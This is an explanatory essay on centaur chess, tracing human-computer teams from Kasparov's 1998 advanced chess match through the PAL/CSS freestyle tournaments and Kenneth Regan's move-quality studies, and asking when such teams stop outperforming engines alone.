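# Centaur chess and the disappearing advantage of human-computer teams

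## What human-computer teams are and how their advantage is measured

Centaur chess is played by teams of people and chess programs, in which the programs advise and the people choose the moves. It developed in the late 1990s, just after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In the 2000s such teams beat the best human players and, by most accounts, the best programs playing alone. The programs kept improving, and the teams' advantage shrank until nobody could measure it in timed play. Writers on AI still cite this history as evidence that people will stay useful alongside machines, or that they won't. Which conclusion it supports depends largely on what "useful" means and on which players and computers were being compared.

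### What an engine does

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, mostly through search and evaluation. To search, the engine tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of possible continuations. It then evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches, giving each a number that is higher the better White's position is. The engine works back from these numbers to the current position, assuming that White always chooses the branch with the highest number and Black the one with the lowest, and plays the move that turns out best for its own side. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

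Plain minimax cannot search very deep because each position offers so many moves. White has 20 legal moves in the starting position, and most middlegame positions offer more. The developers of Stockfish, the leading free engine, say a full search can reach only eight to ten half-moves (moves by one side) in practice, even if the program scores millions of positions per second. Engines search deeper by pruning, or dropping unpromising branches early, and use the time saved to examine checks and other forcing lines. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate that a plain search would have found sooner.

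The evaluation used to be a set of handwritten rules that scored positions in pawns by counting material and adjusting for where the pieces stood. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a neural network that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions. The unit is still the pawn, but a score of 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

Many engines also play with an opening book, a stored table of good first moves. While the game follows the book, the engine doesn't need to search and saves its time for later. People often compile these books, so the phrase "engine alone" is slightly ambiguous. Here it means that no person intervenes once the game has begun. Human work done beforehand, on the program or its book, counts as part of the engine.

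### Centaurs and the formats they play in

Playchess, the internet server of the German software company ChessBase, offered "Centaur" as a menu setting alongside "Human" and "Computer". The word now covers any person or group who plays with one or more engines and makes the final choice of move. Centaurs have competed in three formats with quite different rules about who could enter.

Advanced chess is the oldest form of human-computer team chess. Kasparov launched it in 1998 with a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent each had a computer at the board and an hour for the game. The format excluded help from other people. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

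Freestyle chess dropped the restrictions. In *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7* (2004), Althofer and Klaustermeyer invited "anything that plays chess": individual people, individual computers and any mixture of the two. The first big event followed in 2005, with a $20,000 prize fund from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. Entrants could even telephone a former world champion for advice, according to ChessBase's announcement, *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005). An amateur team won. The name has since passed to an unrelated series of tournaments in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

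An exception to the "anything may enter" rule began with the seventh PAL tournament, in 2007, when the organisers barred fully automatic engine play. Participants had to enter their moves by hand and stay in control of the game. This kept the contest in the spirit the organisers wanted, but it also removed engine-only entrants from the results table, where they had been the natural comparison for the teams.

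Correspondence chess is much older than either and much slower, since players have days for each move. The main international federation allows engines. *Rules and reminders*, a page on a Polish correspondence chess site, describes one recent time control in which players start with 30 days and gain three more after every move. The clock counts only whole days, so a player who answers within 24 hours uses no time.

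| Format | Who may play | Example of a time limit | Time per player for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chess (León, 1998) | One person with a computer | 60 minutes for the game | 60 minutes |
| Freestyle blitz (2004) | Any mix of people and engines, or an engine alone | 7 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | About 8 minutes |
| Freestyle main tournament (2005) | The same | 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move | 70 minutes |
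| Correspondence chess | People, with engines allowed | 30 days plus 3 days a move | 150 days |

In the fastest formats, a centaur has about 12 seconds per move, barely enough to read the engine's output. A correspondence player can run the engine overnight on a single position and spend the next day challenging its analysis. Results from one format may not carry over to another.

### Augmentation and team advantage

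"The team did better" can mean two things. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, a survey of recent chess research, separate them with two short formulas. Write P(H) for the performance of the person alone, P(A) for the AI alone and P(H+A) for the team, all on the same measure. Then:

Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Team advantage = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Augmentation is how much the person gains from having the AI. Team advantage, which research papers usually call synergy, is how much the team gains over its stronger member. Suppose a person scores 50 on a test, an AI scores 80, and the two together score 70. Augmentation is 70 − 50 = 20, and team advantage is 70 − 80 = −10. The person does much better with the AI's help, but the AI would score higher alone.

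A claim of team advantage needs three measurements: the person's score alone, the AI's score alone and the team's score. If an experimenter reports only that people scored 50 alone and 70 with the AI, readers can't tell whether the team had an advantage. The AI alone might have scored 60, which would make the advantage +10, or 80, which would make it −10. If the person's score is missing instead, a team that beats its AI may still do worse than its human expert would have done alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for decisions that have a right answer: the final decision must be correct more often than either the person's own judgement or the AI's.

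Most experiments don't measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of the comparisons included the AI on its own. On average, the teams beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they fell short of the better of person and AI by an average of 0.35. The same researchers had found this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI. Teams in that study beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations and fell short of the better of person and AI by 0.23.

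I would not lean hard on the exact sizes.

The results varied widely between experiments, the studies that tested the AI alone may differ from those that didn't, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only limited human checks. The difference in sign is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that augmentation was larger where the AI alone was stronger than the person, which makes sense because a weak player has more to gain from a strong engine. A large augmentation figure may therefore reflect the AI's strength more than how well the person and the AI work together.

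### Strength in Elo points

In chess the usual measure of performance is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 100 this gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. For d = 400 it gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A team advantage of 50 rating points would mean an expected score of about 57% against its stronger member playing alone.

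Small advantages are hard to detect, and frequent draws make them harder to detect. Stockfish's developers report that top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially in slower play. In their example, an engine wins a match convincingly with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, but its score is only 58.5%, which the formula converts to a lead of about 60 points. A typical freestyle tournament lasts nine games, and with the same mix of results, the margin of error would be roughly 100 points either way. The developers typically need tens of thousands of games to compare engines at this level, far more than any centaur event has had.

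Ratings also mean little outside the group of players that produced them. The PAL tournaments kept their own freestyle rating list, separate from the ordinary Playchess ratings. A centaur rated 2700 on one list and an engine rated 3000 on another may never have played a common opponent, so the difference between their ratings doesn't show which is stronger. Even between the same two engines, the rating gap changes with the test conditions. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, lists a test in which version 17 led version 14 by 164 points from lopsided starting positions and by 72 from more even ones, at the same speed of play.

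### Equal hardware and equal time

A team can also win because it has a more powerful computer. The wiki page reports games in which an engine played a copy of itself with unequal resources. In games of about a minute per side, the copy with eight processor threads scored 74% against the copy with one, a lead of 179 rating points. In much faster games the lead was 327 points. When both copies used a single thread, giving one of them eight times as much time was worth 218 points. No person took part in these games, but if someone had approved every move the eight-thread copy made, its lead would have looked like a large advantage for human-computer teams.

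*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) also finds a large gain from computing power. Across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase is associated with about 242 more Elo points, compared with the 200 the Deep Blue team had planned on. Software improved over the same period, so this correlation can't isolate the effect of hardware. The direct tests used modern engines at time controls far from an hour per game, and the gain from extra threads was already smaller in the slower of the two tests. Neither figure gives the exact correction for a tournament in 2005, but both suggest that a few extra processors could match or exceed any plausible human contribution.

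Freestyle tournaments did not try to equalise computing power. Most entrants used more than one PC, according to the 2008 tournament guide, and the owner of the PAL Group competed with access to Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine. The imbalance could also favour engines without human partners. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor computer finished first among 112 participants in the main stage of the sixth event. It came sixth in the final.

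A fair test pits the team against the engine it uses, in the same version, on the same hardware and with the same total time. The team may divide that time as it likes, because a person might be good at deciding which positions deserve a longer look. But any extra analysis the team requests has to fit within that time. In games of a minute or so per side, Stockfish 15.1 plays about 97 Elo points weaker when it is set to show its two best moves instead of one, and about 235 points weaker when it shows five, because it spends time on alternatives that it would otherwise have discarded. A person who wants several moves to choose from has to choose well enough to make up that loss.

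### The question for AI research

A centaur period is the time during which the machine beats the best people but the team still beats the machine, or P(H+A) > P(A) > P(H). It begins when the machine overtakes the best people and ends when the team advantage falls to zero or below. After that, people's choice of moves no longer adds to the score, though they may still find useful work around the machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the boundary of such work shifts as engines improve.

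The same test applies to research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation from synergy for human and AI scientists, and synergy requires the combined system to beat both the person and the AI working alone. The AI here is an autonomous AI researcher, a system that completes an assigned research task without human help. Chess had a centaur period that ended. Does AI research have one too, and can we use the history of chess to predict when it will end?

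## 1998–2008: the first team tournaments

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, fifteen months after losing to him 4–2. Kasparov responded with advanced chess, in which an engine would check the calculations so that the player could concentrate on plans. He played the first such match in León in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster who later became world champion.

Each player had the engine Fritz 5 and ChessBase 7.0, a program for searching databases of old games. They agreed to use the databases only in games three and four. The match finished 3–3.

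A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He later attributed the difference to the engines, which he said had cancelled his usual advantage over Topalov in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but ten games are weak evidence for it, because a player who scores 60% on average will quite often fail to win a six-game match.

León continued to host advanced chess. Viswanathan Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, then lost the title to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Anand's run suggests that the human player still mattered when both sides had the same software. No engine played on its own in these matches, so they can't show whether a grandmaster with Fritz was better than Fritz alone.

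### Two amateurs win the first freestyle event

Freestyle chess did let engines enter alone. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* (CSS) ran eight freestyle tournaments on Playchess. The first began in May 2005 with a qualifier for untitled players, which drew 48 entrants from 20 countries. Eleven of them advanced to an eight-round main event, joining grandmasters, international masters (one title below) and leading computer teams. The top eight then played four-game knock-out matches for a first prize of $10,000.

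An anonymous entry named ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, finishing one point ahead of the field both times. Spectators guessed that Kasparov was behind it, but he denied this.

ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, 28, coached football and ran the snowboarding programme at a school, and Zackary Stephen, 24, was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Stephen and Cramton (2005), in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, gave their US ratings as 1381 and 1685, ordinary for club players. They used three home PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and mainly consulted the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

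In the knock-out rounds they beat the international master Jörg Blauert, the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and, in the final, the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, whose team included a colleague rated above 2600. All three opponents also used computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the score of the final as 2½–1½, with one win and three draws. Kosyrev was rated 2542. If his rating and Cramton's came from the same list, the Elo formula predicts that Cramton would score less than one point in a hundred games against him without computers.

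Engines playing alone did worse than almost anyone expected. The PAL Group entered two versions of Hydra. In ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the Hydra team said that the 16-processor version, Zor_Champ, had played with no human involvement. It scored 3½ out of 8 and finished 24th. The 32-processor version, Ares01, had some human help and scored 4. Its operators blamed a new program installed two days before the start, but they reported no such problem with Zor_Champ. Later that month the 32-processor Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, 5½–½. Adams played without computer help.

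One unaided engine, Dieb Fritz, reached the last eight and lost to Kosyrev. It was a four-processor server that could examine about five million positions a second. In one of their games, Dieb Fritz, playing White, had its central pawns stuck on dark squares, where they blocked its bishop. Kosyrev's team exchanged most of the other pieces and won an ending in which that bishop was useless. The ending arose more than twenty moves after the pawns had become fixed, well beyond what an engine of the time could search in a complicated position. ChessBase's commentator thought that if the ending was planned, only a person could have planned it.

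ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. It noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with engines. But 32 of the 43 entrants in the main event, about three-quarters, were titled players or leading computer teams, and the other eleven had come through the qualifier. Six places out of eight is therefore close to what their numbers alone would produce. The two amateurs won the tournament four days after the article appeared.

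### The second champion was probably an engine

The second tournament, in March and April 2006, had a shorter time limit of 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. This gave each side about 48 minutes for 40 moves, down from 70 minutes in the first tournament. The main event drew 146 entrants from 35 countries. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster who played in these events and reported on them for ChessBase, counted nearly 100 centaurs. Another 24 entrants let their engines play every game, and 25 switched between centaur and engine play.

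The new engine Rybka, playing without human help, won the main event with 7½ out of 8. Vigi Varkey, a London programmer unknown in the chess world, ran it on a single Pentium PC. According to Nickel's *Freestyle tournament* (2006), only two of about thirty titled players reached the eight-player final.

Zor_champ won the final with 5½ points out of 7 and took the $8,000 first prize. Popular accounts of freestyle chess tend to say that the teams won, so it matters how far this victory was simply Hydra's. ChessBase counted four pure engines among the finalists. Among the other finalists, Nickel identified four centaurs and three engine players using Rybka, which leaves Zor_champ, running on 64 processors, as the fourth engine. *The Week in Chess 597* (Crowther, 2006) credited the victory to "the Hydra machine and its team around Chrilly Donninger", Hydra's chief programmer. A summary in *Brilliancy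 in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006) describes a team "driven by" Hydra.

People were certainly around the machine, and they may have picked openings or even an occasional move, but the accounts indicate that the engine chose most or all of its own moves. This title is therefore hard to count as a win for human-computer teamwork.

Crowther's results table shows that the four engines beat the four centaurs 10–6 in their 16 games against each other. Without Zor_champ and its special hardware, the three Rybka entries still scored 7 out of 12 against the centaurs. This assumes that those entries stayed unaided throughout the final, and 12 games is a tiny sample. The result may also reflect the choice of engine. Nickel assumed that most centaurs in the main event were still using Fritz and Shredder, which they knew well, while most of the unaided entrants ran Rybka. A person with an older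 engine could lose to Rybka even if that person would have improved Rybka's play.

### The remaining six tournaments

For the third tournament, in June and July 2006, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds to give people more time for analysis. About 30 of the just over 100 entrants were unaided engines, again mostly Rybka. Nickel (2006), in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, reported that three of these engines reached the tie-breaks but none reached the final. Zor_champ also qualified for the tie-breaks but did not turn up.

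If unaided engines and centaurs had been equally likely to qualify, one or two engines should have reached the second final and about two the third. Instead, four reached the second and none reached the third. The longer time limit or the centaurs' switch to Rybka may explain this reversal. It may also be partly luck, since Nickel thought the tie-breaks could just as well have gone the other way.

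Vasik Rajlich, the international master who wrote Rybka, won the third final with 5 points out of 7. His team included the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow and the international master Iweta Radziewicz. Three-quarters of the games were draws, compared with 54% in the previous final. Although two teams had machines with eight processor cores, Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, thought that human positional ideas had decided the important games, especially Rajlich's. This was an expert's impression from playing through the games, and nobody reran them with the engines alone to check it.

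| Tournament | Final | Winning entry | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen |
| 2 | April 2006 | Zor_champ | The Hydra project |
| 3 | July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Michal Krasenkow and Iweta Radziewicz |
| 4 | October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| 5 | March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
| 6 | June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
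| 7 | 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| 8 | 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio |

Every tournament after the first had a prize fund of $16,000. In the second through fourth, the top three places paid $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000.

Famous players continued to struggle. Nickel reported in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that most of the grandmasters lost out to computer specialists in the fourth main event. Rajlich's team, the defending champions, finished between 11th and 20th and missed the final, which was limited to the top ten. In *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion*, Nickel called the two Czech winners the big surprise of that final.

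Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth tournament, was a Danish mathematician with an international rating of 2163, a strong amateur level. He played without human teammates, and in the preliminary he used a dual-core computer that he considered below average for the event. Like ZackS, he won despite being far below grandmaster strength and not having the best hardware.

Rajlich won the sixth final. Mission Control, the unaided 32-processor machine, had succeeded in the main event but could not repeat that success in the final. Nickel (2007) noted in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rajlich was the first champion to regain the title, this time with Iweta, by then his wife.

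In the six tournaments before the organisers banned automatic play, unaided engines won the main event at least twice and probably took one title. Centaurs took the other five titles. This is decent evidence that the best teams were stronger than the available engines over this period, though centaurs made up a large majority of entrants in the events for which Nickel gave numbers. It is much weaker evidence that adding a person to a given engine usually helped.

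### How a strong team played a game

Much of the work came before the game. Stephen had watched his engines play more than 10,000 games on Playchess and had tested one line against the Sicilian Defence hundreds of times. He and Cramton switched to that line in the third game of the final against Dobrov because they had found nothing good against the defence Dobrov had used in the first. Of two similar seventh moves, they chose the one they thought more likely to prompt the reply they had prepared for.

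While preparing, teams also caught errors in the engines' opening books. In the second tournament, the Czech team Equidistance won a prize-winning game after its opponent made a poor exchange of knights on move six. The team's Patrik Schoupal said the exchange was a main line in most engines' books.

Once the preparation ran out, ZackS had a routine for choosing moves:

1. They listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on.
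2. Each of them took a few of the lines and analysed them separately.
3. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' verdicts, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.
4. They chose the move themselves.

Comparing engines helped because their evaluations had different faults. If Shredder rated White as better and Fritz rated Black as better, at least one was wrong, and the position was worth more time. It also helped to know how each engine evaluated particular types of position, which Stephen and Cramton listed among their strengths.

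Analysing a line by hand also let the engine search deeper. Suppose an engine could search 16 half-moves ahead in the time available. If a player entered the first six half-moves of a promising line and restarted the search from there, the engine would reach 22 half-moves from the actual position and could find a threat that had been just out of range. An engine's evaluation doesn't count a loss that lies beyond the last position searched, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. But the extra depth covered only the line the player had chosen, so a player with poor judgement could spend ten minutes looking deeply into the wrong move.

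Sometimes the team rejected the engines' choice. In the Dobrov game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move on move 23. ZackS moved the queen instead, to make Dobrov displace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. In the quarter-final against Blauert, they made a rook move when the spectators' engines recommended another. They won both games, but this doesn't prove that the overrides were good, because they may already have been winning before either decision. Stephen thought that Dobrov's position was possibly lost by move 18, five moves before the override.

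Managing the clock mattered as much as the analysis. ZackS knew the first 17 moves of the Dobrov game so well that they gained two minutes from the added time, while Dobrov fell to about 54 minutes. They also inferred from his slow replies that the position was unfamiliar to him. They used their extra time in the middle of the game to test plans with the engines. If their preparation failed, the same method could fail too. In one game against Blauert, they spent a long time on a possible knight sacrifice, reached no conclusion and soon had a position they thought was probably lost.

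Adding people and computers also caused problems. Nickel lost a tie-break in the third tournament while playing with a partner, and concluded that a team needed a strict division of tasks to be better than one person. A Dutch finalist in that event twice played the wrong move because the mouse slipped, and the first slip turned an equal position into a lost one. Engines running automatically avoided such slips, though some crashed.

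### Nickel's match against Hydra

Nickel also played Hydra with the help of other engines, in correspondence games that gave both sides far more time to think. He began a two-game match in September 2004 and had won both games about six months later. A third game, against the 32-processor version, lasted five months and ended in a draw in December 2005. Nickel won 2½–½ overall.

Nickel chose his openings to suit the opponent. In one game he answered Hydra's king's pawn opening with the French Defence, which he didn't usually play. In *Hydra*, his notes on the game, he explained that the French had been rare in contests between people and machines, although it led to the kind of strategic play that suited a person. He also wanted an element of surprise, because he had already played his usual defence against Hydra in an unofficial practice game.

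The result looks stronger in one respect than anything from the freestyle tournaments, because a team directly faced an engine with much better hardware. Adams, a far better player than Nickel over the board, managed only one draw in six games against Hydra without computer help. But Nickel's match had only three games. He was also one of the world's better correspondence players, with a rating of 2586, so the match is weak evidence of what an average person could add.

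Nickel and Hydra met again in the 2006 freestyle final, with 45 minutes each instead of days per move. Crowther reported that Nickel outplayed Hydra, got into time trouble and lost. Hydra had 64 processors by then, so the time limit wasn't the only change. But the loss fits a pattern in which people needed time to turn a good idea into a better result.

### Kasparov's claim about process

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded from ZackS's victory that a weak player with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Writers on business and technology later applied this conclusion to work in general.

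The 2005 results give some support to the first half of the claim, that process beats a strong machine. ZackS scored 6½ out of 8 in the main event, where the unaided Hydra scored 3½ and Dieb Fritz scored 5. But nine months later, Varkey's Rybka scored 7½ out of 8 in a larger field with no human help. If ZackS's score supports the claim, a higher score by a machine on an ordinary PC should count against it. Varkey's entry then scored only 3 out of 7 in the final, which shows how much luck affects a score over eight games.

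There is even less evidence for the second half. ZackS beat Dobrov by a single point over four games. They certainly weren't weak entrants, since they scored 12½ out of 15 in the qualifier and main event, which corresponds to about 280 rating points above their average opponent. But the field was mixed, and only the knock-out matches tested whether they were better than the best grandmaster teams. In the second tournament ZackS failed to reach the final. By the last round Stephen was letting Shredder play alone, with an opening book he had prepared, and it lost to a centaur.

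"Weak" is also a questionable word for the winners. Stephen and Cramton had low ratings as unaided players, but they knew far more than most grandmasters about how engines behaved. In Kasparov's formula, that knowledge falls under "process", but it could equally count as another kind of human strength. Nobody taught ZackS's routine to other players with the same computers to see whether they improved.

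The players who kept returning provide better evidence of a real skill at freestyle. Rajlich won twice and came second once. Williams played in the third final and won the seventh tournament, and ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for the eighth final under a new name, without Stephen. But Rajlich and Williams both missed that final, so the skill was not overwhelming, and Rajlich had the unusual advantage of having written the leading engine. The list of winners doesn't show how much these players added to what their engines would have scored alone. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later addressed that problem by analysing the moves themselves.

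## 2008–2013: measuring the teams' edge as engines improved

After the eighth PAL tournament in 2008, nobody held another freestyle event of similar strength and prize money until February 2014. Engines kept improving meanwhile. Rybka 3 came out in August 2008, and Rybka remained the top program until 2011, when Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish were catching up or overtaking it. In 2013, the evidence on whether teams still had an edge was therefore mostly old games. Regan, an international master who teaches at the University at Buffalo, judged the moves in those games.

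### Judging moves instead of results

Regan had developed his methods to catch players who secretly use engines. He prefers to analyze moves rather than results because a game has many moves but only one result. He explained in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) that a top player may play only 100 games in a year, but those games contain about 3,000 usable moves. A freestyle entrant who played nine games made roughly 300.

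Regan's first freestyle study, in 2010, used Rybka 3 to evaluate moves. Many PAL teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so the evaluations may have been biased towards moves those versions had suggested. In 2013 he repeated the work with the new Stockfish 4. During the PAL years, only Stockfish's predecessor, Glaurung, had existed. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each. A performance is usually one entrant's games in one event. Of these performances, 850 came from the PAL tournaments and the rest from computer championships, long engine matches, correspondence finals and the León matches.

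Stockfish searched each position to a nominal depth of 19 half-moves. Regan then compared its choice with the move actually played, using three measures.

Move matching is the percentage of a player's moves that match Stockfish's first choice. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because two moves can be equally good. Regan found that even strong engines agree with each other only 70-odd percent of the time, and sometimes less.

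Raw average error measures how much worse a player's moves are than the engine's choices, averaged over all the player's moves. If Stockfish evaluates its own choice at +0.48 and the played move at −0.27, the error is 0.75 pawns. If the player's other 29 moves all match Stockfish's choices, the average is 0.75 / 30, or 0.025 pawns per move.

Scaled average error gives less weight to errors when one side is already ahead. Regan's later data show strong grandmasters losing about 0.06 pawns a move in even positions and 0.12 when they are three-quarters of a pawn up. He doubted that they really play twice as badly when they are winning. Regan, Macieja and Haworth (2011), in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, give the correction. If the best move leaves the player ahead by a pawns and the played move by b pawns, then

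Scaled error = ln(1 + a) − ln(1 + b)

After scaling, a slip from +0.30 to 0.00 counts as an error of ln(1.30) − ln(1.00), or 0.26. A slip from +2.30 to +2.00 is also 0.30 in raw terms, but it counts as only ln(3.30) − ln(3.00), or 0.10. Both error measures leave out positions in which either side leads by more than three pawns.

A player can match more moves than another and still have a higher average error. Suppose one player matches 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.030 pawns per move. A second player matches only 55 but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other 45, for an average error of 0.0225.

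### A split result

For the main comparison, Regan compared the 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years, 2005 to 2008. Of the engine performances, 425 came from computer tournaments and 424 from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines on ordinary PCs. The two sets were almost equal in size, so each should have taken about half of the top places if teams and engines had played equally well.

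Freestyle took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by move matching. It fell just short of an even share of the top places on both error measures.

Regan traced the weaker result to the CEGT engines, which made smaller errors than the engines in other computer events. They also had more time, with 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, compared with 110 under the slowest PAL time limit that Regan lists (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move). But each CEGT engine ran on a single processor core, while most freestyle entrants had more than one PC. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having a person with a difference in time that favored the engines and a difference in hardware that favored the teams.

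Much of the teams' lead in matching may come from the kind of positions they reached. In a forcing position, one move is clearly better than the rest, and any competent player is likely to find it. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) estimated how often a player rated 3050 would match the judge's first choice in different sets of games. The figure was 65.0% in the freestyle finals they studied and 59.5% in a set of CEGT games. When they excluded moves after move 60, the figures were 65.7% and 62.2%.

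So the same player would match 3.5 to 5.5 points more often in the teams' positions. Chance alone typically shifts a 300-move performance by nearly three points. With a built-in advantage larger than that, one group could take most of the top 100 places even if both groups chose moves equally well.

The freestyle group also includes the unaided engines that entered the earlier PAL tournaments. A list of top performances is weak evidence of how well the typical team played, or of whether a particular team played better than its engine would have alone.

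Even so, people who chose their own moves, often against the advice of one engine or another, belonged near the top of a list that included the best engines of the time. If human interference had usually done harm, fewer of them should have been there.

### Moves that the judge could miss

Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds judging a move, on one processor thread, which was much less computation than the players had. Regan compared it to a net that can measure how many particles are in the water even though most slip through the holes. Stockfish can likewise miss most errors, because they are too subtle, and still catch enough of the others to rank the players.

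That is a reasonable defence for overall quality. It works less well for overrides, since the best human decisions may be exactly the ones that a 20-second search can't appreciate. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, describes a position from a later tournament in which Black could win with a queen check. The win depended on a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later. Houdini 4 and a newer version of Stockfish than Regan's saw little in the check until a depth of about 30. At depth 19, a team that found the win might have got no more credit than one that exchanged queens and drew. (The centaur playing Black did exchange queens.)

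Some of Regan's wider lists also include computer events from the five years after the last PAL tournament. He pointed out that this puts the teams at a disadvantage, because they had only engines from 2008 or earlier. On the list covering all years, freestyle still led in matching, and its share of the top places for low error moved closer to its share of all the performances listed.

### How large the gap was

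Average error is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how difficult the positions were. To address this, Regan built a model that estimates the probability of each reasonable move from how much worse it is than the best one. He fitted the model to games by players with known Elo ratings. For a new set of games, the model finds the skill level that best explains the chosen moves and converts it into a rating.

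Regan, Biswas and Zhou applied this model to the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL tournaments. They compared the finals with games among seven leading engines of 2007–08 and with 2013 games from TCEC, the main engine championship.

| Games | Rating from all moves | Rating without moves after 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| CEGT engines, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
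| TCEC engines, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams led the engines of their own time by 121 rating points when all moves counted, but by only 56 without those after move 60. The engines had played much longer games, and over a quarter of their moves came after move 60, compared with about 8% of the teams'. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so the 56-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but not overwhelmingly so.

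By 2013 engines playing alone had almost caught up with the earlier teams, and Regan, Biswas and Zhou concluded that the difference "does not survive to today". However, they compared new engines with teams that had used old ones, and a team with a 2013 engine would presumably have been stronger too. Their figures suggest that about five years of engine development added roughly as much strength as a good human partner had in 2008, but they don't show whether a person could still improve on the engines of 2013.

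I'd treat the sizes as rough in any case.

The model was trained on human players rated up to about 2700, so a rating of 3100 lies far outside its training data. Rybka 3 was again used to evaluate the 2007–08 games, which reintroduces the bias that Regan had tried to remove a year earlier. The sixth final also included the unaided Mission Control. In his November 2014 slides, *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, Regan put the teams' gain in 2007–08 at 210 points, without showing how he calculated it. The estimate therefore ranges from 56 to 210 points, depending on the method.

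Regan still maintained in 2022 that the teams of 2005 to 2008 made better moves than a computer alone, telling the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* that he had corroborated this. His ratings of the finals support the claim, but the error measures in his larger 2013 study don't, at least when the comparison includes CEGT.

### Cowen's four ways to add value

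The economist Tyler Cowen, who had discussed freestyle chess in a book about the future of work, drew on Regan's research. The lists he had seen while writing the book resembled ones that used Rybka and Houdini as judges and contained fewer engine-only games, which would have made the teams more prominent. In November 2013, in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution titled *What are humans still good for?*, Cowen asked whether the teams' advantage was about to end. A discussion on a Rybka users' forum had suggested that it might already have ended.

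Cowen listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine:

1. Prune the search, by steering the engine away from unpromising lines.
2. Notice where engines disagree and have them look harder at those lines.
3. Manage the clock, for instance by making the engine recapture a piece at once when there is nothing to think about.
4. Prepare a trap for an opponent's opening book.

He thought the first, third and fourth were getting harder to exploit as programs improved. If an engine already discards most bad lines, a person has fewer left to discard, and an engine that manages its time well gains little when a person hurries it. Programs could also vary their openings to avoid a prepared trap.

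Preparation had been valuable in the PAL years. In 2014, Nickel said that centaurs had been further ahead of engines in round-robin events than in open ones, where players learned their next opponent at short notice. That fits Cowen's fourth point, although the finals also had stronger centaurs, which may explain part of the difference.

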